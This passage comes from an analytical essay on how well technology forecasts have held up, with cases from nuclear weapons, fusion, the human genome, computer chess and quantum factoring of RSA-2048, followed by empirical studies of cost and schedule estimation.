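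A forecast that assumes "every possible effort" holds only if that effort is made. Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, recalled that in the autumn of 1942 German physicists told him to expect nothing for three or four years, so he abandoned the bomb. The Americans had heard almost the same estimate and spent $2 billion on building one.

### The Soviet bomb

After 1945, American officials wrongly forecast when the Soviet Union would build an atomic bomb, even though they knew how the bomb worked and the United States had already built one.

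| Forecast made | By whom | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 1941 | MAUD Committee | Material for a first bomb by the end of 1943 | July 1945 |
| November 1941 | National Academy of Sciences committee | American bombs in three or four years | July 1945 |
| December 1944 | Groves | First uranium bomb around 1 August 1945 | 31 July 1945 |
| October 1946 | Central Intelligence Group | Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953 | August 1949 |
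| July 1948 | US intelligence agencies | Soviet bomb in mid-1953, or mid-1950 at the earliest | August 1949 |

The Soviet Union tested its bomb on 29 August 1949. On 20 September, three weeks later, Central Intelligence Agency analysts still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date. The 1946 forecast was reasonable for its time, since its range began only a few months too late. But the forecasts didn't improve over the next three years, because the analysts learned very little about what was happening inside the Soviet project.

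Groves's forecast was less accurate. In 1945 he said the Soviet Union might take as long as twenty years to build an atomic bomb, partly because he believed it lacked good uranium ore. Soviet engineers found ore in East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Central Asia, and the spy Klaus Fuchs gave them a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, the two scientists who oversaw American weapons research, had made a more accurate forecast in September 1944. They expected any country with good scientific and technical resources to need three or four years to reach the point the Americans had reached by then.

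The first American test came four years after the MAUD report. Adding four years to August 1945, when Stalin made the bomb an urgent priority, gives August 1949, the month of the first Soviet test. This calculation relies partly on hindsight, because Western officials didn't know when the Soviet effort had begun in earnest. But it shows that they already had a good idea of how much work a bomb required. They misjudged how fast the Soviet Union would do that work, which depended on ore, spies and orders that the Soviet government kept secret. MacIntyre had named rivals who hide their plans as a source of unpredictability, and this is a clear example.

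Wilbur Wright had faced a similar problem after he flew. In *Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute*, a letter written while rivals were trying to catch up, he held to his prediction that anyone else would need at least five years to solve the problem of flight independently. He noted that two years had passed since three aviation pioneers in France predicted that someone there would surpass the brothers' flights within three months. Chanute admitted in a letter of January 1908 that he was more worried about the competition. Later that year, Henri Farman flew 27 kilometres between two French towns. Wright had already been flying in public in France for weeks, so nobody can say whether the French would have needed the full five years without him.

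The nuclear cases support a narrower version of the route claim. In 1939, knowing about fission wasn't enough to forecast when a bomb would be built. Physicists could give useful dates once they could estimate the material required and name the plants that would produce it, but those dates were useful only to people who also knew how hard their own side was working. This fits the exception Yudkowsky made for people inside the leading project, but not his suggestion that even a good forecast seldom reaches beyond a year or two, since the committee of November 1941 made a good forecast nearly four years ahead.

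### How the cases were chosen

Yudkowsky's examples are famous because the forecasts failed so badly. People who said in 1850 that powered flight was decades away were right, but few people remember their forecasts. Someone who predicted every New Year's Day from 1804 to 1903 that no one would fly a powered aeroplane within ten years would have been right the first 90 times and wrong the last ten.

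Yudkowsky accepts that many such forecasts came true, but argues that the people who made them would have said the same thing whether or not they were going to be right. The New Year's forecaster illustrates this. Her 90 percent record required no knowledge of wings or engines, and it would not have helped anyone in 1900 tell whether flight was near.

His selection includes experts who overestimated the wait but omits those who underestimated it, such as Wright's rivals in France. Both kinds of error support the claim that people can't tell how close they are. But a reader who sees only the pessimists may conclude that breakthroughs usually come sooner than experts think, and these cases aren't evidence for that.

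Some contemporaries forecast flight correctly. In *Anticipations*, published in 1901, H. G. Wells wrote that a successful aeroplane would have flown and come home safely long before the year 2000, and "very probably before 1950". That same year Wright, by his own account, said that men would not fly for fifty years. Wells knew far less about gliders but made the better forecast, because he gave a date by which flight would probably have happened and allowed that it could happen much sooner. However, his forecast would have been just as correct if the first aeroplane had flown in 1949. A young engineer could have concluded from it that flight was worth working on, but not whether to hurry.

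Wells's predictions are also easy to cherry-pick. In the same book, he doubted that aircraft would ever matter much for transport and could imagine submarines doing little except suffocating their crews. But in his 1914 novel *The World Set Free*, a scientist unlocks atomic energy in 1933, the year Szilard thought of the chain reaction. Someone who cited only Wells's successes could make the future look predictable, just as Yudkowsky's examples make it look unpredictable.

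Comparing nuclear forecasts before and after fission partly avoids this problem, because the technology and many of the people stay the same. But the atomic bomb is also a selected case, since it is famous because it worked, and a government at war paid whatever it cost. The 1941 committee could assume that its country would make every possible effort, and it did, but most people who forecast research can't count on that.

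## Exact goals: where forecasts held and where they failed

An exact test of success is not enough to forecast when a technology will arrive. Fusion has been hard to forecast even though researchers have known almost exactly what a reactor must do since the 1950s, though they have never had a wartime budget. Sequencing the human genome, beating the world chess champion and breaking a standard form of encryption also have exact tests. The genome was finished two years before its official target date, and a computer beat the world chess champion thirty years later than the most famous forecast.

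### What a fusion reactor has to achieve

Fusion joins light atomic nuclei into heavier ones and releases energy. The easiest fuel is a mixture of deuterium and tritium, two forms of hydrogen. Their nuclei repel each other, so they fuse quickly only at around 100 million degrees or more. At that temperature the fuel is a plasma, a gas of charged particles, which constantly leaks heat. In 1955 the British engineer John Lawson calculated how well a reactor must retain that heat.

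A simple version of his criterion compares heating with leakage. Suppose each cubic metre holds *n* nuclei, half of each kind. The rate of fusion is then (n²/4)⟨σv⟩, where ⟨σv⟩ measures how readily the nuclei fuse at a given temperature. Each reaction leaves an energy *E* in the plasma, and the rest escapes with a neutron. The plasma's heat is 3nT, with the temperature *T* in units of energy, and it leaks away at a rate of 3nT/τ, where τ is called the confinement time. The plasma keeps itself hot if

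(n²/4)⟨σv⟩E ≥ 3nT/τ, which means nτ ≥ 12T/(⟨σv⟩E)

For a given fuel, the right-hand side depends only on temperature, and at about 170 million degrees it is roughly 2 × 10²⁰ seconds per cubic metre. A plasma with 10²⁰ nuclei per cubic metre, a few hundred thousand times thinner than air, would have to hold its heat for about two seconds. Lasers can crush a pellet of fuel to such a high density that it has to hold its heat for far less than a billionth of a second.

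*Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan* (1976), from ERDA, the US government's energy research agency, used the same product of density and time for an easier target called break-even, where the fusion power equals the power needed to heat and confine the plasma. Fusion researchers could therefore test whether each machine succeeded and measure how far it fell short if it didn't. But a power station needs walls that survive the neutrons and a supply of tritium, as well as a plasma that passes the test.

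### Bhabha's twenty years

In August 1955, a few months before Lawson finished his report, the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha opened a United Nations conference on atomic energy in Geneva. He predicted that within two decades "a method will be found for liberating fusion energy in a controlled manner". Time's *The Atomic Future* reported this as useful electric power by 1975, which is harder to achieve. Some scientists at the conference thought him highly optimistic, but he insisted he was being conservative.

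Bhabha argued that nothing in basic science showed controlled fusion to be impossible. This was a reason to expect it some day, but it did not support the figure of twenty years. Others guessed similar dates. According to ITER's *When fusion was almost there*, Amasa Bishop, who ran the American fusion programme, thought it reasonable to hope for a full-scale power-producing device "within the next decade or two", but nobody had one by 1975.

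### Dates with a price attached

The American plan of 1976 was much more careful. ERDA's planners gave five schedules, which they called Logics, and tied the date of a demonstration reactor to how much the government was willing to spend.

| Schedule | Demonstration reactor | Total cost, billions of 1978 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Logic I: research at an arbitrary level of funding | Perhaps never | – |
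| Logic II: moderate growth | Early 21st century | 16.2 |
| Logic III: aggressive | 1998 | 15.5 |
| Logic IV: accelerated | Early to mid-1990s | 14.8 |
| Logic V: maximum effective effort | Around 1990 | 20.1 |

Logic II would have cost more in total than Logics III and IV, mainly because the laboratories would have paid running costs for longer. The dates also depended on results. For the tokamak, a doughnut-shaped magnetic chamber that was then the favourite design, Logic III ended in 1995 in its optimistic version and in 2005 in its pessimistic one. But the choice of Logic affected the dates more, and the planners wrote that need, intent and funding were "finally decided by others".

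When people joke about fusion's timelines, its supporters often reply that the money never came, and the figures support them. In 1997 the United States spent about $230 million on magnetic fusion, worth less than $100 million in 1978 dollars. Even Logic II had called for more than $550 million that year. In 1986 the government finished a large machine of another design, the magnetic mirror, and closed it without running any experiments. ERDA's planners had warned that research at an arbitrary level of funding might never lead to a practical power system.

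The 1998 date depended on funding that Congress did not provide, so it is unfair to count it as a plain error. But it might still have been wrong if Congress had paid. The government did fund the first big step, the Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor at Princeton, which was planned to start in mid-1981 and started in December 1982. It was designed to reach break-even, but by the time it closed in 1997 its highest fusion output was only about a quarter of the heating power. In the early 1980s physicists had found that the harder they heated a tokamak's plasma, the faster it lost its heat. ERDA's planners had not overlooked this kind of problem, since the first of the 21 items on their list of things to establish was how plasmas behave as machines grow larger and hotter.

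Funding and results also affect each other. Falling oil prices made fusion seem less urgent in the 1980s, and disappointing results from experimental machines probably made its budget easier to cut. Anyone who wanted an actual date in 1976 therefore had to predict both how the plasma would behave and how much money Congress would provide.

### Two fusion projects that got their money

Two later projects are a better test of the funding argument. The National Ignition Facility in California, which crushes fuel pellets with 192 laser beams, opened in 2009 with a programme that aimed to reach ignition by the end of September 2012. Ignition here meant that a pellet released more energy than the lasers delivered. Computer simulations had predicted success, but the real pellets collapsed less evenly than the simulated ones, and the programme missed its deadline. The facility reached ignition on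 5 December 2022, when the lasers delivered 2.05 megajoules and the pellet released 3.15. This took thirteen years instead of the forecast three, even though the government had paid for the machine and the goal was exact.

That result also passed only one of several exact tests. The lasers drew about 300 megajoules from the grid, and the pellet released about 1 percent as much energy. Bhabha's forecast was 47 years too early if he meant any controlled release of net energy, and it is still unfulfilled if he meant electricity.

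ITER, a tokamak in southern France, has seven partners, including the European Union, China and the United States. It should produce 500 megawatts of fusion power from 50 megawatts of heating, but it will not generate electricity. When the partners signed their agreement in 2006, they expected to switch it on in 2016. They later moved the date to 2019, then to 2025, and in 2024 they moved it again, to 2034. The last change is a smaller setback than it appears, because the machine now planned for 2034 will be more complete than the one planned for 2025. The date for running it on deuterium and tritium slipped by four years, from 2035 to 2039.

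Large sections of ITER's vacuum chamber didn't fit together properly, cooling pipes corroded, and the pandemic held up factories. Most of the delays had little to do with unknown physics. ITER's builders could list their steps, so they had a route by the definition used here, but they misjudged how fast seven partners would follow it.

In 2026 no fusion plant supplies electricity to a grid. The National Ignition Facility has raised its record fusion yield to 8.6 megajoules, about four times the laser energy. Private companies promise much earlier dates than ITER. Helion, an American company, agreed in 2023 to supply Microsoft with fusion power from 2028. That forecast has an exact test and a deadline, so it can soon be scored.

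### The human genome and the word "complete"

The Human Genome Project set out to read the order of the roughly three billion letters of human DNA. Its American sponsors, the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Energy, published their first five-year plan, *Understanding Our Genetic Inheritance*, in April 1990, and work under it began on 1 October. They expected the whole project to take 15 years, according to NHGRI, the American genome research institute. The encyclopedia entry *Human Genome Project* gives a target date of 30 September 2005 and a budget of about $3 billion.

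The project repeatedly ran ahead of schedule. The Department of Energy's *Research Goals* explains that the agencies replaced their first plan in 1993, two years early, because progress had been faster than they expected. In October 1998 they brought the finish date forward to 2003, according to *1998*, a page in an official timeline of the project. They produced a rough draft in June 2000 and declared the sequence complete in April 2003, after twelve and a half years.

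Biologists in 1990 already had the basic method for reading a genome. Frederick Sanger had developed a way of reading short stretches of DNA in the 1970s, and laboratories had used it to read the whole genomes of viruses. To read a longer stretch, they broke it into overlapping pieces, read each piece and matched the overlaps. The machines of 1990 were too slow and expensive to do this for a whole human genome, so the forecast depended on future inventions, but these only had to make a working process faster and cheaper. According to the copy of the 1990 plan kept by Oak Ridge National Laboratory, technology for almost every part of the work had improved in the previous two years, which let the planners set more specific goals.

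Competition that nobody could have predicted in 1990 also helped. In May 1998 the biologist Craig Venter announced that a new private company would sequence the genome in three years. Five months later, the public project set itself an earlier completion date.

The agencies also kept their date because of what they counted as finished.

| Year | What researchers announced | What was still missing |
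|---|---|---|
| 2000 | Working draft of about 90 percent | More than 150,000 gaps |
| 2003 | 99 percent of the gene-rich part, with under one error in 10,000 letters | About 400 gaps and most of the highly repetitive DNA, about 8 percent of the genome in all |
| 2022 | Every letter from end to end, in one cell line | The Y chromosome, which that cell line lacked (published in 2023) |

The last 8 percent of the genome was difficult because it is repetitive. Sanger's method reads several hundred letters at a time, and when the same passage repeats for thousands of letters, the pieces match in too many places to show where they belong. New machines solved this by reading tens of thousands of letters at a time, which no laboratory could do in 1990.

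By the agencies' 2003 definition of "complete," the 15-year forecast was more than two years too long. The work took over 31 years, about twice the forecast, if "complete" means every letter of the genome. Both definitions are exact. Biologists knew how to do 92 percent of the work and finished it early, but they had no method for the other 8 percent, which they finished about 17 years late.

This counts as a success for the forecast mainly because most users of the genome wanted the genes, but it doesn't prove that the whole genome was predictable.

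### Chess before and after the rating curve

In 1957, the AI pioneers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, unless the rules barred it from competing. (Simon (1998) confirmed in an email that he presented their paper at a meeting in 1957, though people often date the prediction to 1958, when it appeared in print.) Deep Blue, an IBM computer, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in May 1997, forty years after the prediction.

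Simon and Newell based their forecast on what computers could already do and on how fast research was moving. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reproduces their evidence. One program designed small electric motors, one played "a pretty fair game of checkers", and several could play rudimentary chess. Simon and Newell argued from the speed of progress without knowing how far rudimentary chess was from the world title, and chess players didn't yet have an international rating scale to measure that distance.

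An exact goal did make the failure obvious, since no computer was chess champion in 1967. In the same talk, Simon spoke of machines "that think, that learn, and that create". Gigerenzer and Goldstein recount that the mathematician Richard Bellman called it irresponsible to use such terms without defining them. Simon also predicted that within ten years most psychological theories would take the form of computer programs, or of qualitative statements about programs, and people can still argue about whether that came true.

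Simon and Newell even knew the basic mechanism. In 1950 the mathematician Claude Shannon had described how a computer could play chess by looking ahead through moves and replies and scoring the positions it reached. But they had no measurement of how much better a program would play if it looked further ahead.

That measurement came in the early 1980s, when Ken Thompson of Bell Labs made versions of his program Belle play each other at different depths. Each extra level of depth added roughly 200 rating points. A player who is *d* points ahead can expect to score

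1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

of the available points, so a 200-point lead is worth about 76 percent. A player has about 35 legal moves in a typical position, but a program can skip lines that can't affect its choice, and then each extra level takes only about six times as much computing. So a computer six times faster would gain roughly 200 points, and engineers already knew how quickly computers were getting faster.

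Chess ratings let forecasters measure how far programs were behind Kasparov and how fast they were improving. In 1990 Deep Thought, Deep Blue's predecessor, had a rating of about 2,550, and Kasparov's was about 2,800. The inventor Ray Kurzweil estimated that the best programs were gaining about 45 points a year. At that rate, they would close the gap in five or six years, in 1995 or 1996. Kurzweil predicted a win by 1998. Deep Blue won its first game against Kasparov in 1996 but lost that match, then won the rematch a year later.

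People who relied on their feeling for the game did worse. In 1988 Kasparov said no computer would beat a grandmaster before 2000, and Deep Thought did so within the year. Optimists had also been wrong about chess. In 1968 John McCarthy, who later thought it impossible to predict when human-level AI would arrive, bet the Scottish player David Levy that a computer would beat him within ten years, and McCarthy lost.

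The extrapolation could have failed if extra depth had stopped helping at the highest level, where nobody had yet tested it. But by 1990 this was a specific doubt about one curve, which a forecaster could check against new results every year.

### A distance that shrinks

RSA-2048 is a widely used form of encryption. Its security depends on how hard it is to find the two prime numbers whose product is a given 617-digit number. Anyone can check a claimed answer by multiplying, so the test for success is exact. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor published a method by which a quantum computer could find the primes.

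A quantum computer stores information in qubits, which make errors so often that engineers plan to combine many physical qubits into one reliable "logical" qubit. The number of physical qubits needed to break RSA-2048 is therefore a natural measure of how far away that goal is. It is like the 1,000 parts that the bank's first forecaster had to count, except that the number keeps falling. According to *Factoring 2048 bit RSA integers with a half-million-qubit modular atomic processor* (2026), it fell from about a billion in 2010 to about a million in 2025.

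The clearest comparison is between two estimates of how many qubits a quantum computer would need to factor a 2048-bit RSA integer. In *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours*, Gidney and Ekerå (2019) estimated 20 million. In *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers*, Gidney (2025) estimated fewer than a million, running for less than a week. Both assumed a flat grid of qubits, each connected only to its neighbours, with one error per thousand operations, so the whole reduction came from better methods.

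One of those methods, found by Clémence Chevignard, Pierre-Alain Fouque and André Schrottenloher in 2024, uses remainders to do arithmetic on a 2,048-bit number with fewer than the 2,048 logical qubits that researchers had assumed were needed to hold it. To multiply 17 by 23, for example, a computer can multiply their remainders after division by 3, 5, 7 and 11. The answer, 391, is the only number below 1,155 that fits all four results. A quantum computer can process such small remainders one at a time and keep only an approximate total. Their version needed about a thousand times as many of the most demanding operations as the 2019 method. Gidney reduced this to about twice as many as the 2019 method, with some 1,400 logical qubits.

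He also stored idle qubits more densely. Of his logical qubits, 1,280 are idle most of the time and take 430 physical qubits each. The 131 active ones take 1,352 each, and a working area takes another 170,352. The total is 897,864, which he rounded up to a million to be safe. If each idle qubit had taken as many physical qubits as an active one, the idle qubits alone would have needed 1.7 million.

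Gidney wrote that he saw no way to cut the number of qubits by another factor of ten without changing his assumptions about the machine. Nine months later, *The Pinnacle Architecture* (Webster, Berent and colleagues, 2026) changed one of those assumptions by letting qubits connect to others further away, and cut the number tenfold, to fewer than 100,000. In October 2026, *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues, 2026) reduced it to 22,593, using a type of qubit that strongly resists one of the two basic kinds of error.

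| Estimate | Physical qubits | Running time | Change to the assumed machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå, 2019 | 20 million | 8 hours | – |
| Gidney, 2025 | Under 1 million | Under a week | None |
| Webster and colleagues, February 2026 | Under 100,000 | About a month | Connections between more distant qubits |
| Pappalardo and colleagues, October 2026 | 22,593 | 3.14 days | Qubits that almost never suffer one kind of error |

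The rows for 2026 can't be compared directly with the first two, because a smaller number of much better qubits may be harder to build than a larger number of ordinary ones. The October estimate assumes qubits that go about a hundred years without one kind of error, far longer than anyone has measured. If they went only about an hour without it, Pappalardo and colleagues estimate that the machine would need about 45,000 qubits. Most of the researchers behind the October estimate work for Alice & Bob, a company that develops these qubits, and Webster and colleagues work for Iceberg Quantum, which designs architectures for quantum computers. Both groups have published their calculations, but their companies benefit if their approach looks close to success.

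Even on the stricter comparison, a factor of 20 in six years means that the distance halved about every 17 months. Suppose the largest machine has *M* qubits and doubles every *b* years, while the number needed, *N*, halves every *a* years. They meet after

t = log₂(N/M) / (1/a + 1/b)

years. The best processors have at most a few hundred qubits, according to *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (2026). Take 500 qubits, doubling every two years, and a target of one million. If the target stays fixed, the wait is 22 years. If the target also halves every year and a half, the wait is a little over nine. These are illustrative figures, since the formula ignores the quality of the qubits, and the machines might grow faster or slower. But they show that a forecaster who counts only the progress of the hardware could be wrong by more than a decade.

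We also can't assume that the target will keep falling forever. Current methods need at least about 1,400 logical qubits, and the October design already uses only about 16 physical qubits for each. Further reductions also depend on ideas nobody has had yet. In 2019 no one could have listed the tricks of 2024, though someone could have noticed that researchers kept finding new ones.

Outsiders may soon find it harder to follow this trend. Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, studied a different form of encryption, which protects Bitcoin. They cut the number of qubits needed to break it by a factor of nearly 20, to under half a million. They withheld the details and instead published a mathematical proof that their method exists, because they think researchers should stop publishing improved attacks in full.

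### What the experts expect

For the *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025*, part of a yearly survey, Mosca and Piani asked 26 experts when a quantum computer will be able to break today's public-key encryption. The experts answered with probability ranges. Averaged across the experts, the low and high ends of these ranges were 28 and 49 percent for within ten years, and 51 and 70 percent for within fifteen. The chance therefore reaches 50 percent between about 2035 and 2040.

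The Global Risk Institute's *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2023 Executive Summary* put the upper end of the ten-year figure at 27 percent for 2022. Mosca and Piani (2024), in *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2024 Executive Summary*, put it at 31 percent for 2023 and 34 percent for 2024. The next year it jumped to 49 percent. The rise suggests that these experts aren't assuming a constant hazard rate. The early rises of three or four points could mean that an expected date was getting closer. The 15-point jump suggests that some of the experts changed their minds, or that the panel changed.

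The survey has no track record yet because none of its ten-year forecast windows has closed. The Global Risk Institute's *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2024* (2024) discloses that Mosca and Piani's firm sells protection against quantum computers. That is a reason to check how they choose and question their experts, but it doesn't show that the experts' answers are wrong.

Gidney agrees with a draft American government timetable under which organisations would start phasing out vulnerable encryption after 2030 and stop using it after 2035. He doesn't expect a large enough machine by 2030, but he would rather not have security depend on slow progress.

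### Which forecasts held

Every forecast in this table had a test that was exact, or that someone could have made exact by adding a sentence.

| Forecast | Years expected | Years taken |
|---|---|---|
| Genome, 1990, as the agencies defined completion | 15 | 12.5 |
| Genome, 1990, if it meant every letter | 15 | 31.5 |
| Chess champion, 1957 | 10 | 40 |
| Chess champion, 1990 | 8 | 7 |
| Controlled fusion, 1955 | 20 | 67, if the 2022 result counts |
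| Fusion demonstration reactor, 1976, with aggressive funding | 22 | More than 50, without the funding |
| Switching on ITER, 2006 | 10 | 28, on the current schedule |
| Laser ignition, 2009 | 3 | 13 |

An exact goal is not enough to forecast a date. Chess is the best evidence, because the goal stayed almost the same between 1957 and 1990 while the forecasts became much more accurate. The later forecast was easier because it covered a shorter period, but Simon and Newell's error was far too large for that to explain all of the improvement. Between the two forecasts, researchers had learned how much playing strength they gained from each increase in computing power.

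The genome and the later chess forecast support the claim about visible routes. In both cases people already had a working process and needed to do much more of it. Laser fusion counts against a loose version of the claim, because its physicists understood the mechanism and had built the machine but had never seen a pellet behave as their simulations predicted. ITER shows that a forecast can be wrong by a factor of nearly three even when the steps are listed. RSA-2048 falls in between, because Gidney could count every operation the machine has to perform, but engineers have not yet shown they can build and control a million qubits of the quality he assumed.

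A funder can better judge whether a route is visible by asking whether anyone has already carried out each step on a small scale and measured what happened when they did more of it than by looking at how detailed the plan is. By 1990 biologists had done this with DNA and programmers had done it with chess. ERDA's planners named their fusion machines, gave starting dates and worked out the budget for each year to 2005, but in 1976 researchers were still planning the experiments needed to make those measurements. Calling a route visible because the project finished on time would make the claim true by definition, and a funder can't use that test in advance.

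## Whether forecasts improve as a technology becomes better understood

The chess and genome forecasts suggest that predicted dates become more reliable once people have measured how a working process responds to more effort. But a few famous projects can't show how often this happens, because anyone can pick examples that fit the pattern. Several researchers have instead collected forecasts for dozens of projects and compared them with the results.

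### Weapons that needed small and large advances

RAND advised the US Air Force on which weapons to develop, so it needed to know how far to trust early estimates. Marshall and Meckling's *Predictability of the Costs, Time, and Success of Development* (1962) studied 22 military systems, including fighters, bombers, cargo planes and missiles. It divided the latest estimate of each system's unit production cost by the earliest, so a factor of 3 means the estimate tripled.

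Before any adjustment, the factors ran from 1 to almost 58. Part of this came from inflation and part from the military buying fewer units than planned, which makes each one more expensive. Two analysts separately corrected for both effects. Technical experts then rated how large an advance each system needed.

| Technical advance sought | Number of systems | Average factor, first analyst | Average factor, second analyst |
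|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 6 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Medium | 6 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| Large | 10 | 5.0 | 3.4 |

Cargo planes had some of the smallest forecast errors. They often used engines that were already flying in other aircraft, and they didn't have to fly faster or farther than existing bombers. Missiles, by contrast, needed computers that could steer them without a pilot, and many also needed types of engine that few people had built.

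Four of the ten most ambitious systems nevertheless cost within 20 percent of their first estimates. For three of them, the earliest estimate Marshall and Meckling could find dated from fairly late in development, when engineers already knew much more. This fits the idea that knowledge improves forecasts, but it also means the table doesn't separate the effect of an advance's size from the effect of when the estimate was made.

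The evidence on dates is thinner. For the ten systems with usable records, development took 1.5 times as long as predicted on average and 2.5 times as long in the worst case. Marshall and Meckling report that dates were more accurate for modest projects, but they give no breakdown. Cost overruns are still some guide to delay, because contractors who ran into technical trouble usually kept the performance target and let the cost rise or the date slip. They faced stiffer penalties for missing the target than for being late or over budget.

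Marshall and Meckling called their cost data "particularly messy". Some of the latest figures were still estimates because the military had cancelled the system or hadn't finished it. When the experts rated the advances, they may also have known which programmes had gone badly, and that would make the pattern look stronger than it was.

### Spacecraft and technology readiness levels

In the 1980s, NASA introduced a more systematic way of rating a technology's maturity, a scale of technology readiness levels that runs from 1, when scientists have observed the basic principle, to 9, when the finished system has flown a successful mission. *Technology Readiness Level, Schedule Risk and Slippage in Spacecraft Design* (Dubos, Saleh and Braun, 2007) compares the readiness levels of 28 NASA programmes at their start with how late they finished.

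| Level | What engineers have done | Average delay, as a share of the planned time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Observed the basic principle | – |
| 2 | Described a possible use | – |
| 3 | Shown by analysis and experiment that the critical function can work | – |
| 4 | Made components work in a laboratory | 78% |
| 5 | Made components work in realistic conditions | 57% |
| 6 | Demonstrated a prototype in realistic conditions | 20% |
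| 7 | Demonstrated a prototype in space | 19% |
| 8 | Qualified the complete system for flight | 7% |
| 9 | Flown it successfully | – |

Because a spacecraft's parts can be at different levels, Dubos and colleagues averaged the levels, giving more weight to expensive parts, and rounded the result down.

The range of delays was also narrower for more mature technology. On a curve fitted to the worst cases, the longest delay falls from about 210 percent of the planned time at level 4 to about 20 percent at level 8. But at every level at least one programme finished almost on time, so immature technology did not always lead to a long delay.

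They used these figures to advise managers that a programme starting at level 6 should add 43 percent to its schedule to have an 80 percent chance of finishing on time. A manager with a five-year plan should therefore promise a little over seven years.

These numbers are less precise than they look, since there were only about six programmes at each level. The curve for the average delay accounts for 94 percent of the variation among five averages, but individual programmes would fit it much less closely. Averaging the levels also assumes that they are evenly spaced, but under the definitions the step from 4 to 5 need not be as big as the step from 7 to 8.

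*An Assumptions-Based Framework for TRL-Based Cost and Schedule Models*, by El-Khoury and Kenley, sorts forecasting methods that use technology readiness levels (TRLs) by how much they assume. The safest methods assume only that the levels come in order. More useful methods also assume that a level means the same thing for different technologies, which makes them less reliable. The paper's results support a recommendation by the US Congress's spending auditor, the Government Accountability Office, that programmes wait until their technologies are mature.

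The GAO once wrote that "there is no way to estimate how long it would take" to build a satellite whose critical technologies are still at an early stage of discovery. McCarthy held a similar view of human-level AI. Dubos and colleagues present their figures as a refinement of the GAO's statement, because a manager at level 4 can at least add 78 percent to the schedule estimate and be right on average. However, the study includes no programmes below level 4, the stage at which components already work in a laboratory. It shows that forecasts improve as engineers test more of the route, but it can't show how accurate forecasts are before anyone has found a mechanism.

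### Following the same plants as engineers learned

Projects with immature technology may differ from others in many ways, such as size or management, so a better test is to follow each project as its builders learn more about it.

*Understanding Cost Growth and Performance Shortfalls in Pioneer Process Plants* (Merrow, Phillips and Myers, 1981) compares estimated costs with final costs for 44 plants. Chemical, oil and minerals companies had built the plants in North America, most of them using new technology, and had estimated the cost of each plant several times. The earliest estimates, made during research and development, averaged 49 percent of the final cost. Later ones averaged 62, 78 and 83 percent, and the last, which engineers made once the detailed design was complete, averaged 93 percent.

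The estimates also became more consistent. At first, those within one standard deviation of the average ranged from 27 to 72 percent of the final cost, but by the end they ranged from 85 to 101 percent. Companies had typically expected even their earliest estimates to be right on average, give or take 40 percent.

Merrow and colleagues removed the cost of external events such as inflation, new regulations, bad weather and strikes, which managers often blamed for overruns. They found that most of the remaining error depended on how new the technology was, how complex the plant was, and how well the company had defined the project and its site. An early estimate was often for a plant in "Anytown, U.S.A." because nobody had yet chosen a site.

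This is the strongest evidence so far that forecasts improve with understanding, though it concerns costs rather than timelines and includes only plants that companies finished. A company might have abandoned a plant after learning it would cost three times the estimate, so the sample may be missing the worst forecasts.

### The cone of uncertainty

Barry Boehm's *Software Engineering Economics* (1981) illustrates the same idea with a diagram in which an estimate made at the start of a software project could be wrong by a factor of four in either direction. A team might estimate a two-year project at six months or at eight years. The range narrows as the team works out what it is building, so the diagram looks like a cone lying on its side. Steve McConnell popularized it in the 1990s as the "cone of uncertainty".

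Many people thought the cone summarised data. In *The Cone of Uncertainty*, a book chapter published on Leanpub, the programmer Laurent Bossavit describes teaching it to software engineers until he realised that he didn't know what it meant. He later found a footnote in Boehm's book saying that Boehm had determined the ranges "subjectively". A 1990 paper by Luiz Laranjeira nevertheless described them as empirically validated, and McConnell then cited that paper in support of the cone. *Software Development's Cone of Uncertainty* (2019), from McConnell's company Construx, still describes the cone as the degree of error found in the estimates of skilled estimators.

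Little (2006), in *Schedule estimation and uncertainty surrounding the cone of uncertainty*, tested the cone against project records from his employer, the software company Landmark Graphics. The range of uncertainty about how long projects would take stayed nearly the same from beginning to end instead of narrowing.

In *Cone of Uncertainty*, McConnell (2018) calls the cone a best case, meaning that a badly run project may do worse. This makes the claim safer but much harder to test, since a supporter can explain any project outside the cone by blaming bad management. Bossavit concludes that the cone has no predictive power.

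Shape of Code's *Multiple estimates for the same project* (2021) plotted 882 estimates from 121 Landmark projects and pointed out that the upper edge of the cone follows from arithmetic alone. A manager who is ten months into a project can't estimate its total length at less than ten months. If the project ends up taking twenty, the estimate can be too low by a factor of two at most. After sixteen months, the maximum factor is 1.25. Even a manager who guessed at random would therefore seem to get better at avoiding underestimates, which can mislead anyone studying forecasts.

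A fair test of whether forecasts improve is whether people get better at predicting the work that remains. Suppose a team always expects its remaining work to take half as long as it does. It expects ten months when twenty remain, and one month when two remain. Its forecast of the total becomes much more accurate because less work is left to predict, but the team is no better at predicting that work.

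This problem doesn't affect the spacecraft study, which used only the estimates made when each programme began. It probably explains little of the improvement at the process plants either, because the last estimates there were made when the design was finished but much of the construction remained to be done.

### Costs that fall at a steady rate

The price of many products falls by a roughly constant percentage each year. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, used historical data on 53 technologies to work out how far ahead such a trend can be trusted. They treated the logarithm of the cost, *y*, as a random walk with drift:

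y(t+1) = y(t) + μ + n(t)

μ is the drift, or average yearly change, and n(t) is a random shock with standard deviation *K*. The shocks are permanent. If a shortage of materials makes a product more expensive this year, next year's change starts from the higher price, and the price does not tend to return to the old trend.

To forecast the cost τ years ahead, an analyst averages the last *m* yearly changes and assumes that the average will continue. If the shocks are independent, the variance of the error is

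K²(τ + τ²/m)

The first term comes from future shocks, which add up year by year. The second comes from the analyst's error in estimating the drift, which matters more the further ahead she forecasts. Past data shrink only the second term, so even a perfect record of the past wouldn't remove the uncertainty about future shocks.

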